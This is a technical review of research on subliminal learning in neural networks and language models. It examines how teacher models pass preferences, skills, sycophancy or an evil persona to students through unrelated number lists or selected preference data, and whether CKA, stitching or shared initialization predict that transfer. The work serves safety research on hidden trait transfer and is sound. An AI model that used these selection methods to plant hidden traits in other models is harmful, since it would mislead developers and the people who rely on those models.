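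Transfer can vary with the training prompts even when the models stay the same. Li and colleagues trained students on a cat-preferring Qwen2.5-7B teacher's replies to three kinds of prompt. The students named the cat in 90.8% of their answers after training with number prompts, 63.1% with random gibberish and 34.3% with medical questions, compared with about 3% for an unbiased model. Li and colleagues think that random inputs activate more of the network and so overlap more with the trait question, but three kinds of prompt are too few to test this well.

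### Later steps and visible changes

Li and colleagues also tried to extend the theorem beyond the first step. They split each later student step into a part that always helps and two parts that depend on how far the networks have drifted and on the teacher's other training examples. The helpful part adds up over time. They treat the other two as noise that averages out, which is plausible, but they don't prove it. In their digit network, the student's steps were noisy but kept pointing towards the task.

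*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proves that a student gains the trait over the whole of training if the total of the contributions pushing it towards the trait is larger than the size of the total remaining error. The theorem is correct but of little use for predicting transfer before training, because both totals depend on the path that training actually takes. The paper also makes a useful point about unrelated models. A teacher's text may favour the trait when the teacher scores it, but whether it does so when the student scores it has to be tested separately.

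Zhang and Chen describe a measure that researchers can calculate before the student trains. They trained a network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, then made the teacher by training a copy further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the original network and trained only on the teacher's outputs for digits. Zhang and Chen tested whether it began to confuse trousers with sandals.

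Their measure starts from the smallest change in weights that would reproduce the teacher's new digit outputs. Call this D_visible, since it is the part of the teacher's change that can be recovered from those outputs. The "susceptibility" is

χ = (g · D_visible) / (g · D)

where g is the direction that most increases the swap. A value near 0 means that the digit outputs contain almost no trace of the fault, and a value near 1 means that they contain nearly all of it.

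In two small convolutional networks, χ was about 0 and so was transfer. In a narrow fully connected network, χ was about 0.45 and the student made the swap 41% as often as the teacher. In a simulated quantum circuit, χ was 0.73, estimated from fewer inputs, and the student made the swap 95% as often as the teacher. The set of architectures is small, and the figures for the fully connected network are noisy. But transfer ranged from almost none to almost complete even though every student started from the same checkpoint as its teacher.

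So χ can distinguish between cases that shared lineage cannot. But using it requires the teacher's weights from before and after the teacher acquired the trait, and knowing which trait to look for.

### Compatible output heads

Brockers and colleagues do not require the two networks to share a starting point, and work out which parts of the networks have to match. In the digit experiment, the hidden layers turn each image into a list of numbers, the latent representation. Two linear maps take this list as input. The class head turns it into ten digit scores, and the auxiliary head turns it into the extra outputs that the student learns to copy.

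The theory gives two conditions for transfer. First, the student has to learn the teacher's latent representation from noise well enough that it also matches on real digits. Second, the student's class head has to be close to the teacher's final class head. The student's class head isn't trained in this experiment, so it has to be close from the start. If both conditions hold, the two networks must give similar digit scores.

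The auxiliary head largely determines whether the student can meet the first condition. Each extra output is a weighted sum of the latent numbers. If both networks use the same weights for these sums, the student can match the teacher's outputs by making its latent numbers match the teacher's. If there are at least as many independent sums as latent numbers, that is the only way to match them exactly. The argument requires a student flexible enough to imitate the teacher but not so flexible that it overfits the noise. The two networks' hidden layers can start out different and even have different architectures.

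Brockers and colleagues also calculate what happens when the networks start from the same weights except for random differences between the auxiliary heads. Let r be the size of those differences relative to the original head weights. On average, the cosine between the student's and teacher's weight changes falls to at most

(cosine with matching heads) / √(1 + r²)

The 89% of the original alignment that remains at r = 0.5 falls to 71% at r = 1, though the formula is an approximation for small differences. Increasing the number of extra outputs does not solve the problem, because their weights are distorted too.

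If the hidden layers and the auxiliary head are both random, the student learns a randomly rotated version of the teacher's representation. Its class head then reads the wrong directions, and transfer fails. An exactly rotated copy would still have a CKA of 1 with the teacher, and a stitching connector could undo the rotation and remove any penalty. Both similarity measures would therefore indicate a perfect match even though the student could not classify digits.

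Even when networks start from identical weights, transfer can collapse if the latent representation is very large, because noise in training makes the heads drift apart. Experiments by Brockers and colleagues broadly support these predictions.

Li and colleagues disagree, and call a shared initialization "a strict prerequisite". In their digit network, the student's accuracy was 75% with the teacher's initialization and about 10%, no better than guessing, with a different one. However, a completely different initialization normally changes the student's output heads as well. If it did here, Brockers and colleagues' theory predicts the same failure, so the result does not show that the hidden layers have to match.

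The theory is harder to apply to language models, which have a single output layer for the whole vocabulary. Brockers and colleagues suggest that the part of this layer that produces number tokens could act as the auxiliary head, and the part that produces words such as "cat" as the class head. They cite a finding by Andrew Lee and colleagues that models from one family often arrange their tokens in similar ways, even at different sizes. If the suggestion is right, traits could spread between models of different sizes within a family. Brockers and colleagues leave open whether the theory extends to families that split text into different tokens, whose output layers have no obvious way to be lined up. Experiments that fine-tune teacher and student from one base model cannot test the idea, because both models start with the same hidden layers and output layer.

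### Log-probabilities and shared structure

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, leave weights out of their theory and consider only the probabilities that a model gives to responses. This lets them explain effects that cross between model families. Their assumption, which they call log-linearity, is that

log P(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(p, r) · φ(s)

where s is a system prompt, p is a user's prompt and r is a response. In other words, two lists of numbers are enough to calculate the log-probability of any response. One list, φ, depends only on the system prompt, and the other, ψ, depends only on the user's prompt and the response. Each list has roughly 10,000 numbers, which is very few compared with the number of possible prompts and responses.

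The evidence for this comes from *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) by Golowich, Liu and Shetty, who found that the approximation is good in a range of modern models and improves steadily as the lists get longer. They also found that the structure is absent from a model with random weights and appears early in pretraining. If this structure explains transfer, transfer depends on similar pretraining rather than on starting from identical random weights.

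In this theory a trait is a direction. For a preference for owls, the direction is

v = φ("you love owls") − φ(no system prompt)

A training example is aligned with the trait if ψ(p, r) · v is positive, which means that the owl prompt makes the response more likely. A teacher with the owl prompt tends to write such responses. The log-probability of a response with the prompt minus its log-probability without it, averaged over everything the teacher writes, is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ that is never negative. Each list of numbers may be only slightly aligned with owls, but fine-tuning combines the effects of thousands of lists.

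The same reasoning applies to text that no owl-loving teacher wrote. Developers often train models on preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred response, r⁺, and a rejected one, r⁻. Aden-Ali and colleagues score each pair by how much a system prompt strengthens the preference:

score = [log P(r⁺ | s, p) − log P(r⁻ | s, p)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

If the preferred response is ahead by 0.2 without the owl prompt and by 0.5 with it, the pair's score is 0.3. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs, remove any that directly concern the trait and train a student on the rest. The theory predicts that the student will behave as if it had the system prompt. They tested this with animal preferences, replies in another language and an evil ruler persona, and report that the effects also appeared in students from other model families.

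To predict transfer between families, the theory must also assume that ψ is approximately the same in different models and hardly changes during fine-tuning. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Shetty, Syla and Li, 2026), a set of lecture notes on the same work, states this assumption explicitly. The formal theorem, as presented in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026), is narrower and requires the model that scores the data to be close to the one that the student starts from. It shows only that the student's changes correlate with the effects of the system prompt across the selected examples, and does not guarantee any particular answer to a question about favourite animals.

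Feng and colleagues found that number lists from a Qwen teacher do not affect a Llama student as much as a Qwen student. If ψ were the same everywhere, the two effects should be about equal. The most natural explanation is that models share ψ to different degrees for different kinds of text. Most models have learned similar things about ordinary English, but their predictions about which random number follows another are much less likely to match. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) draws the same contrast between selected preference data, whose effects reach different student models, and the original form of subliminal learning, whose effects do not.

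The selection method does not always work, even with ordinary text. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a test on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The researchers trained one student on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs from a preference dataset and another on 25,000 random pairs. The selected pairs raised sycophancy by less than 3% compared with the random ones. A dataset may not contain enough useful pairs for a given trait, and the theory does not predict how many are needed.

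Log-linearity suggests a more relevant similarity measure than CKA. Researchers could compute the likelihood of the teacher's carrier data under the student, with and without the trait's system prompt. If the prompt raises that likelihood, as it does under the teacher, both models associate the data with the trait. This comparison doesn't require the teacher's weights and works across architectures.

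### Similar outputs and dissimilar representations

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that a close match between a student's outputs and its teacher's implies similar internal representations only for some ways of measuring the difference between outputs.

Nielsen and colleagues studied models that turn an input into a vector f(x), give each possible output its own vector g(y), and calculate probabilities from the dot products f(x) · g(y). Most language models calculate probabilities this way in their last layer. Earlier work had shown that if two such models use vectors with the same number of dimensions and give exactly the same probabilities, then under mild conditions one model's f is an invertible linear transformation of the other's. Nielsen and colleagues asked whether this still roughly holds when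 the probabilities are only close.

Two models can provably have an arbitrarily small KL divergence between their output distributions even when no linear map comes close to turning one's representation into the other's. To construct such a pair, the vectors are arranged so that each input points most strongly to one output, which is the same in both models, while the order of the other outputs differs. Lengthening the output vectors then makes both models assign nearly all probability to that same output, so the KL divergence approaches zero while the representations stay as different as before.

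KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely outputs. Suppose that after a list of numbers, one model gives the word "cat" a probability of 1 in 100,000 and another gives it 1 in 100 million, and that their predictions are otherwise the same. The KL divergence is below 0.0001 in either direction, even though "cat" is a thousand times as likely under one model as under the other. A hidden preference could easily consist of differences like this.

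Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove a positive result for a different measure. Logits are the scores that a model turns into probabilities. Logit distance is the square root of the average squared difference between two models' logits, after centring them so that they sum to zero for each input. In the "cat" example, the two models' logits for "cat" differ by about 6.9 relative to the other words, so the logit distance is large. The bound is

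mean CCA ≥ 1 − (logit distance)² / (m μ)

Mean CCA measures how closely two representations are linearly related, and equals 1 if one is a linear transformation of the other. Here m is the number of dimensions in the representation, and μ measures how much one model's logits vary in the least variable direction that the representation uses. A small logit distance therefore guarantees similar representations, but the guarantee is weak if the logits hardly vary in some of these directions.

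A small KL divergence limits the logit distance if no output has a probability below some minimum, but the limit is too loose to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that minimum can be at most 1 in 50,000, so the bound allows the squared logit distance to be more than 23 million times the KL divergence.

Nielsen and colleagues also found this difference in practice when they distilled image classifiers with each measure as the loss. On a simple artificial dataset, every student classified 99.9% of the inputs correctly, but mean CCA with the teacher was 0.58 after training on KL divergence and above 0.99 after training on logit distance. On pictures of birds, a linear classifier could recover attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's representation, but did only slightly better than chance on the KL students' representations, even though those students were good at naming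 the birds.

Ordinary distillation minimises the KL divergence between teacher and student, and training on text sampled from the teacher does the same on average. So a student can reproduce its carrier data very well without adopting the teacher's representation. These results concern only the last layer, and Nielsen and colleagues did not study hidden traits. The bounds are averages over a particular set of inputs, so two models that agree closely about number lists could still disagree about animals. The results therefore cannot replace a theory of how carrier data and trait questions are linked.

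### Implications for the three measures

Most of these papers do not discuss CKA, stitching or mode connectivity as predictors of trait transfer. Entries marked "inferred" follow from the papers' theories but are not stated in them.

| Theory | CKA | Stitching | Linear mode connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-initialization theorem | Near 1 for every pair it covers, so it cannot rank traits (inferred) | Almost no penalty for any pair it covers (inferred) | Almost no barrier for any pair it covers (inferred) |
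| Links between carrier data and trait (Li and colleagues; Zhang and Chen) | A high score is compatible with gaining or losing the trait (inferred) | A low penalty is too, because the connector can hide the difference (inferred) | Transfer can vary widely among pairs with no barrier (inferred) |
| Compatible output heads (Brockers and colleagues) | Similar hidden layers are not required (stated), and a rotated copy scores 1 without transfer (inferred) | The connector can undo a rotation that prevents transfer (inferred) | Not required, since hidden layers can start from different random weights (inferred) |
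| Log-linearity (Aden-Ali and colleagues) | Useful only if it reflects agreement about the carrier data and the trait (inferred) | Useful only under the same condition (inferred) | Not required, since effects cross between architectures (inferred) |
| KL and logit distance (Nielsen and colleagues) | Even identical outputs allow a score below 1, because CKA is sensitive to stretching (inferred) | A small enough logit distance implies a low penalty at the last layer (inferred) | No prediction (inferred) |

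## Small-network experiments that measured similarity and transfer together

Small networks take little compute to train, so researchers can run hundreds of teacher–student pairs and change one part of a network at a time. Three groups have used them to study similarity and transfer, and their conclusions conflict. Chauhan and Shah trained digit classifiers and concluded that CKA predicts transfer. Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues (2025) used a small transformer in *Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models* and concluded that CKA predicts transfer only when restricted to the directions that carry the trait. Brockers and colleagues concluded that traits can transfer between networks whose hidden layers start out completely different, as long as their output heads match. The groups varied different things and did not all measure similarity at the same stage of training.

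### CKA and accuracy in digit classifiers

Chauhan and Shah used a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs. They trained the teacher on handwritten digits for five epochs (passes through the data). They then trained the student for five epochs to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, using 60,000 new noise images in each epoch. When both started from the same weights, the student classified 54.3% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

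To vary the similarity between the two networks, the researchers moved the teacher's starting point:

teacher's starting weights = student's starting weights + λ × (random noise)

The noise had the same variance as the weights, and λ took 16 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1.5. At each value they trained networks with five random seeds and computed CKA between the second hidden layers on 10,000 test digits. As λ rose, CKA fell from 0.96 and the student's accuracy fell to chance, along similar S-shaped curves. The correlation between CKA and accuracy was 0.98. Accuracy had fallen about halfway to chance when CKA was near 0.85, and transfer had disappeared once CKA was below about 0.70.

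The correlation is hard to interpret because λ also determines how far apart the two sets of starting weights are. The distance between them grows in proportion to λ, and their expected cosine similarity is 1/√(1 + λ²), which falls from 1 to 0.55 over the sweep. Two quantities that both change steadily along a sweep will nearly always correlate strongly. Over these 16 values, λ and the expected cosine have a correlation of about −0.995, which can be calculated without training any network. The sweep therefore can't show whether CKA predicts transfer any better than weight distance does.

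CKA should predict transfer better than weight distance in at least one situation. If someone reordered the hidden neurons in the teacher's starting network, along with their connections, its weights would be far from the student's, but CKA and the amount of transfer would stay the same. To find out how often this matters, researchers would need many teacher-student pairs in which the two measures disagree.

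The noise also changed the output weights, which is a bigger problem. In the theory of Brockers and colleagues, a mismatch between output heads is enough to weaken transfer. Their r, the size of the mismatch relative to the original weights, equals λ in this sweep. So their theory predicts, without using CKA, that accuracy will fall as λ rises.

In a second sweep, Chauhan and Shah kept the starting weights identical and raised the teacher's learning rate, so that the teacher moved further from the common starting point. These are some of their results, averaged over five seeds:

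| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 75.5% | 43.2% |
| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.0003 | 94.3% | 54.3% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the teacher still classified digits very well, but the student learned nothing useful from it. CKA fell only from 0.96 to 0.89 as transfer disappeared, whereas in the first sweep more than half of the transfer remained at a CKA of 0.89. A developer who chose a safe CKA threshold from one sweep would therefore predict transfer poorly in the other, even though the task and the type of network are the same.

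The lowest learning rates in the table show a different limit on predicting transfer from similarity. The teacher with the lowest rate probably stayed closest to the student's starting weights, but its student did worse than those in the next few rows because the teacher had learned less and so had less to pass on.

### Several teachers at once

Chauhan and Shah tested whether the student succeeds because the extra outputs contain information about digits, or because a shared initialization lets it use that information. They averaged the extra outputs of several teachers with different initializations. The student's accuracy was 64.3% with one teacher, 34.8% with two, 24.3% with three and 19.8% with five.

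They also estimated how much the extra outputs revealed about the digit in an image. The estimate stayed between 1.84 and 2.00 bits regardless of how many teachers they averaged. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes 3.32 bits. They concluded that the information was still there but that the student could no longer use it.

That is probably right, but the measurement doesn't quite show it. The paper estimated the information from the outputs on real digits, while the student saw only the outputs on noise. Two sets of outputs could be equally informative on real digits but differ in how much a student can learn from them on noise. The paper also exaggerates in calling 19.8% "essentially chance", since that is nearly twice the rate of guessing.

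Averaging also makes the signal smaller, but that did not cause the decline. When the researchers scaled the average back up, accuracy with five teachers fell further, to about 14%. Incompatible teachers seem to interfere with one another, but the paper gives no CKA scores for this experiment, so it doesn't test CKA as a measure of compatibility.

### Which parts of the network have to match

Freezing layers of the student during training shows which ones have to change. When Chauhan and Shah froze the first layer, the student's accuracy fell from 42.3% to 15.2%. When they froze the output layer instead, accuracy was 38.2%, which was within the noise of 42.3%. Li and colleagues found much the same in a network with one hidden layer. Their student reached 73.1% with both output heads frozen and 75.2% with nothing frozen. When only the extra-output head could change, the student scored 8.4%,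 the same as before training.

So the student learns the teacher's skill by changing its hidden layers. These layers may not need to be similar to the teacher's beforehand, since the student may learn that similarity during training.

Starting accuracy varies a good deal across these experiments. Chauhan and Shah report 42.3%, 54.3% and 64.3% for what seems to be the same basic set-up, and attribute the differences to different groups of random seeds. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran a similar experiment with 100 seeds, where accuracy averaged 55.3% but ranged from 26% to 76%. Groups of five seeds could easily differ by several points, but the 22-point gap between Chauhan and Shah's lowest and highest figures is larger than chance would usually produce. Results are therefore safer to compare within an experiment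 than between experiments.

Shared initialization alone also doesn't predict how much a student will learn. Each of the 100 students started from the same weights as its teacher, but some learned far more than others.

Brockers and colleagues tested which parts of a teacher and student network have to match for transfer to occur. The two networks started with identical weights, then one part of the student was given new random weights before it trained. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and each condition used 20 seeds. New weights in the first hidden layer, the second or both made transfer less efficient, but adding enough extra outputs restored it. New weights in the auxiliary head, which produces the extra outputs, greatly reduced transfer. New weights in the class head, which produces the digit scores, prevented transfer, however many extra outputs there were.

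In the best case, the student's hidden layers started from random weights unrelated to the teacher's. The networks had 500 extra outputs, the student trained on a million noise images per epoch, and the researchers froze the heads that might otherwise have diverged. Although the student had never trained on a picture of a digit, it reached 96.82% accuracy on real digits, compared with 96.86% for the teacher.

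Transfer also occurred when the student had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, and when the teacher was a fully connected network and the student was a convolutional network, which processes images through small filters. For the convolutional student, the researchers used noise with smooth patches, because noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel does not reliably activate such filters. However, as their theory predicts, very narrow students could not reproduce the teacher's outputs, and very wide ones overfitted the noise.

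In the class-head experiment, the student's class head takes no part in distillation, so replacing it does not affect how the rest of the student trains. The hidden layers are the same with either head, both before and after training, and so is any measure of their similarity to the teacher's hidden layers, such as CKA. But the student can classify digits with the original head, while with a random head it does no better than guessing on average.

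It is less clear what the experiments with random hidden layers imply about CKA. Brockers and colleagues measured the similarity of heads and of weight changes, but not CKA, so their results don't necessarily show transfer at low CKA. Two wide networks with independent random weights can have a fairly high CKA, because each roughly preserves the similarities between inputs.

These results help explain why Chauhan and Shah found such a tight relationship. Their sweep changed the hidden layers and also made the output heads less compatible. In a separate test, they gave the whole output layer new random weights, and accuracy fell from 64.3% to 9.3%. When they replaced only the weights for the three extra outputs, it fell to about 38%. The hidden layers probably matter too, because their network has only three extra outputs, and Brockers and colleagues needed more than that to overcome a mismatch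 in the hidden layers. Repeating the sweep with noise in only the hidden layers, and then in only the heads, would show how much each contributes.

Transfer collapses in networks with a very wide last hidden layer, even when teacher and student start from identical weights. Brockers and colleagues also traced this collapse mainly to drift in the student's auxiliary head. Freezing that head made the decline much slower, while freezing the class head did little to prevent it.

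These experiments are also relevant to mode connectivity, although none of them measured a loss barrier. A forum post, *Subliminal Learning, the Lottery-Ticket Hypothesis, and Mode Connectivity*, suggests that a shared initialization gives teacher and student the same sparse set of important weights, and that a straight path of low loss then lets the student move towards the teacher. It proposes giving part of the student new random weights and checking whether transfer falls in proportion to the share of important weights destroyed. Brockers and colleagues ran similar tests, and transfer survived when every hidden layer was new. There is no straight line between the weights of a fully connected network and those of a convolutional one, so no barrier can be measured there. Linear mode connectivity is therefore not necessary for transfer in digit classifiers, though it could still make transfer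 easier.

Carrier data also affects transfer in digit classifiers. Li and colleagues found that random noise transferred more digit-classifying ability than real pictures of digits. Brockers and colleagues found that when the student saw only 1,000 noise images per epoch, its accuracy levelled off at about 29%, however many extra outputs they added. With one extra output and far more noise images, accuracy peaked at about 83%.

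### Similarity along the trait direction

Okatan and colleagues tested whether overall similarity is the right thing to measure. They used BERT-tiny, a very small transformer that turns a sentence into a vector of 128 numbers. Their sentences all followed one template with three gaps, each filled with one of ten words. Each sentence had a public label, which recorded whether the words in the first two gaps were the same, and a private label, which was a yes-or-no value. They calculated the private label from all three words using a formula, and intended it to be unrelated to the public one.

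The teacher learned both labels, while the students learned only to match the teacher's probabilities for the public label. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the private label from each student's sentence vectors. Leakage is the probe's accuracy minus 0.5, the accuracy expected from guessing. It measures information that someone could extract from the student, not a change in the student's behaviour, since the student has no output for the private label.

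The researchers also introduced trait-subspace CKA here. They trained a probe on the teacher to find the single direction in its sentence vectors that best predicts the private label. They then projected both networks' vectors onto that direction, which gives one number per sentence for each network, and calculated CKA from those numbers. With one direction, CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of numbers, so a score of 0.630 means a correlation of about 0.79, and a score of 0.241 means one of about 0.49.

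| Student's starting weights | Distillation data | Global CKA | Trait-subspace CKA | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from trained teacher | Same | 0.979 | 0.630 | 0.236 |
| Copied from trained teacher | Different | 0.975 | 0.608 | 0.218 |
| Independent, first seed | Same | 0.845 | 0.241 | 0.120 |
| Independent, second seed | Same | 0.922 | 0.207 | 0.133 |
| Independent | Different | 0.974 | 0.248 | 0.200 |

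Okatan and colleagues conclude that independent students resist transfer even when global CKA is above 0.9, and that transfer depends instead on similarity in the trait direction. Their experiment gives little support to this idea. The idea is still reasonable, because CKA computed on all the activations can easily miss a difference in one small direction.

The main difficulty is that the students with copied weights started as copies of the fully trained teacher, which had already learned the private label, rather than sharing only its random initialization. A probe on the teacher was 71.9% accurate, a leakage of 0.219. The copied students had leakages of 0.236 and 0.218, so they had kept what they started with. A copy given no further training would have the teacher's leakage and a score of 1 on both kinds of CKA. The comparison therefore shows how much of the private label survives further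 training, and doesn't test whether a shared initialization helps a student acquire it.

The independent students are more relevant, but their results don't favour the trait-subspace score. The student trained on different data had much higher leakage than the first independent student (0.200 against 0.120), although their trait-subspace scores were almost the same (0.248 and 0.241). Global CKA ranks all five students correctly by leakage, while the trait-subspace score puts two in the wrong order. The correlation with leakage is 0.90 for global CKA and 0.83 for trait-subspace CKA. The table doesn't show that global CKA is worse, but five students are far too few to show that it is better, especially as some of the differences in leakage are small.

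The paper also describes the leakage of 0.12 to 0.13 as chance, but its confidence intervals exclude zero for both independent students (0.090 to 0.154 for the first and 0.093 to 0.170 for the second). Some information about the private label was therefore readable in both.

The leakage may not have come from the teacher, however. There are only 1,000 possible sentences, so a probe with 128 inputs might predict the private label better than chance even from a network with random weights. Okatan and colleagues don't report results for such an untrained network, or for a student that learned the public label without a teacher, which would show how much of the leakage comes from learning the public task. Without these controls, it is unclear how much of the 0.12, or of the 0.200, is transfer.

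The trait-subspace score also has a problem, because it uses the teacher's axes for both networks. If a student's sentence vectors are an exact but rotated copy of the teacher's, global CKA is 1, and a newly trained probe can recover the private label as well as it could from the teacher, so leakage is the same. But the label now lies along a different direction, so projecting the student onto the teacher's direction measures something else, and the trait-subspace score could be close to zero.

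CKA is useful for comparing separately trained networks because it ignores rotation, but this version does not. Nothing makes independent networks store a label along the same axes, so they will tend to score low whether or not they have learned it. Copied students still have the teacher's axes, so they will tend to score high. The score may therefore mostly show which students are copies, which the researchers already knew.

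A fairer version would first use unrelated sentences to find the rotation that best aligns the two networks, then compare them along the trait direction. The original version could still be useful when the student shares the teacher's output weights, because those weights respond to particular directions. But in this experiment a new probe is trained for each student, so leakage does not depend on the teacher's axes.

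The researchers also tried to lower leakage by penalising student activations along the teacher's trait direction. The trait-subspace score fell from 0.630 to 0.541, but leakage fell only from 0.236 to 0.212, which is within the confidence interval for the student without the penalty. These figures do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that this kind of control reduces leakage to "null levels".

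### Similarity before and after the student trains

A similarity score can be misleading when researchers calculate it after the student has trained. Suppose 100 pairs of networks all start with a CKA of 0.5, and transfer succeeds in 50 of them because those students had more data. Successful transfer brings the networks closer together, so those pairs end with a CKA of 0.9 while the others stay at 0.5. The final CKA separates the successes from the failures perfectly, even though researchers could not have used the starting CKA to predict which pairs would succeed, since it was the same for all of them.

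Okatan and colleagues measured similarity after distillation. They note that distillation on the public task can raise global CKA even when the networks start from independent weights. Their independent students' high global CKA scores may therefore partly reflect what they learned about the public label.

Chauhan and Shah do not say when they measured CKA. At λ = 0, the teacher and student start with identical weights, so their CKA would be 1 before any training. The reported value is 0.96, so at least one of them had already been trained. If they compared the trained teacher with an untrained student, the score was available before the student was trained and could count as a forecast. If they compared two trained networks, some of the correlation of 0.98 may simply reflect that students that learned more from the teacher became more like it.

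The timing is clearer in the experiments by Brockers and colleagues. They changed the student's layers and heads before the student trained, so the changes must have caused the differences in transfer. The match between the student's class head and the trained teacher's can also be measured before the student trains, but their scores for how similarly the two networks' weights changed can be computed only once the student has started to train.

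At each training step, Kitkana and Arora also compared the weight change that would best help the student copy the extra outputs with the one that would best help it classify digits. The two changes pointed in slightly similar directions on 78% of steps, with an average cosine of only 0.0075. When the researchers removed the part of each step that helped with digits, digit accuracy fell from 55.3% to 10.1%, but the student copied the extra outputs as well as before.

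Removing the link between carrier data and trait stopped transfer, even though the link was very weak at any one step. This is good causal evidence for the theories that explain transfer by that link. Researchers with examples of the trait could in principle measure the link at the student's starting point and use it to forecast transfer. Kitkana and Arora did not test whether its strength early in training explains why some of their students reached 76% and others only 26%. That would be a much more useful test of prediction than another sweep of λ, because all of those pairs shared an initialization.

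Kitkana and Arora temporarily weakened the link with liminal training, which at first holds the student's extra outputs close to their original values and then gradually releases them. This slowed the student's progress on digits early in training but did not stop transfer, and final accuracy was still 49.0%.

### From digit classifiers to language models

The student that started from random hidden layers and matched its teacher refutes the claim that subliminal learning always requires similar starting weights. The tests with random class heads show that similarity between hidden layers doesn't guarantee transfer. But because these experiments used digit classifiers, they can't show how often either situation arises in language models, or which kind of similarity matters most there.

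The most obvious difference between the digit networks and language models is that the digit networks have separate output heads, so researchers can train one head and leave the other alone. A language model uses one output layer for every token. Brockers and colleagues expect the requirement for compatible heads to be stricter in language models, because carrier tokens and trait tokens are only approximately separate within that layer.

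The clearest failure in these experiments has no obvious counterpart in a language model. A digit student with a random class head can't turn what it has learned into correct labels, but any language model good enough to use as a student already has a meaningful output layer and can produce the word "cat" in suitable contexts. If transfer between two model families fails, it is more likely because the carrier data changes the student in the wrong way than because the student can't produce the word.

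The traits also differ greatly in size. In the digit experiments, the trait is the teacher's entire task, so it has a large effect on the hidden layers. Chauhan and Shah also computed CKA on real digits, the same kind of input on which they tested for the trait. These conditions are very favourable for CKA, so the correlation of 0.98 gives little reason to expect CKA to predict something as small as a language model's preference for cats. Chauhan and Shah acknowledge that they have not validated CKA as a diagnostic in realistic distillation.

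They also compared two language models and found evidence against relying on output layers alone. They told a model that it loves a particular number and checked whether this made it more likely to name an unrelated animal as its favourite. For 18 of 20 animals, at least one of the numbers they tried had this effect in the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B. In the base version, this was true for only one animal, although the two models' output weights had a correlation of 0.979. The base model may have been worse at following the instruction, and the experiment did not involve training one model on another's outputs.

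The mechanism may also differ between small classifiers and language models. Blank and colleagues explain subliminal learning in language models as the student learning a steering vector, a fixed direction added to its activations that shifts its behaviour towards the trait. They tested this in a digit classifier by freezing the student's weight matrices and training only its biases, which add the same amount to a layer's activations whatever the input. The student's accuracy stayed close to 10%, although ordinary training of all the weights produced transfer. Learning to recognise digits seems to require changes to the activations that depend on the input, while adding a fixed vector may be enough to make a language model prefer cats.

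## Language-model experiments that vary what teacher and student share

Pretraining a language model is expensive, so researchers can rarely build a teacher and a student that differ in only one respect. Most of the early evidence on ancestry came from pairs of released models that differed in almost everything. Newer experiments use small models to separate the effects of initialization, training data, size and architecture.

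### Failures between base models

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the effect, reported that it occurs only when the teacher and student share a base model. The one apparent exception in the experiments was that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass animal preferences to each other. OpenAI probably trained both from the same checkpoint, which would make this result consistent with the rule.

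Blank and colleagues looked for the reason in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. From each model, they extracted a steering vector for each of ten traits, four animals and six emotions. They tested whether adding a model's own vector to its activations helped it predict text from a teacher with that trait. If Qwen's cat vector makes Qwen better at predicting a cat-loving teacher's numbers, training on those numbers should push Qwen towards a preference for cats.

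The vectors reliably helped a model predict its own text, but not the other model's. OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers and had no effect on how well it predicted Qwen's prose. The vectors helped in every test between two versions of OLMo-3-7B, Instruct and Think. These results suggest why number lists work badly between families, though they measure how well a model predicts text, not what a trained student prefers.

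*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a more direct negative result, for a skill instead of a preference. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3.6-35B on text from a teacher that was better at counting letters. In one set-up, the student's accuracy rose by 32.5 points to 59.8%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. With Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano as the student, accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron reached 80.9% when the researchers trained it on letter counting directly, so it could learn the skill but did not learn it from Qwen's text.

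Many comparisons between families also don't control for how well each student learns from any teacher. For example, Feng and colleagues found a gap between their Qwen and Llama students that could reflect lineage, but Llama could also be a poor student whoever teaches it. They ran each setting only once, though shorter runs with two seeds per student showed the same gap.

There is some evidence that Llama is a poor student. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, two Llama-3 students hardly changed under the usual training recipe, although the researchers could recover the teacher's prompt from the training data. The students did acquire preferences when the researchers added 16 random tokens or emojis to their system prompt, or trained only the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors. To measure the effect of lineage, researchers would need to compare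 the Qwen-to-Llama result with a Llama-to-Llama result under the same recipe.

### Pythia and OLMo models that differ in known ways

Tang and colleagues ran the most thorough comparisons. They used Pythia-160M and its PolyPythia variants, which differ in initial weights, training data order or both. They also used OLMo models with about a billion parameters from the DataDecide project, which trained one architecture on several corpora.

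All of these are base models, which continue a text instead of answering questions. The researchers therefore measured a preference as the probability of an animal's name after openings such as "My favorite animal species is the". They made each teacher by fine-tuning a model on 50 such sentences, all ending with the same animal. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and students trained on 10,000 of its filtered continuations. Control students trained in the same way on continuations from the original model.

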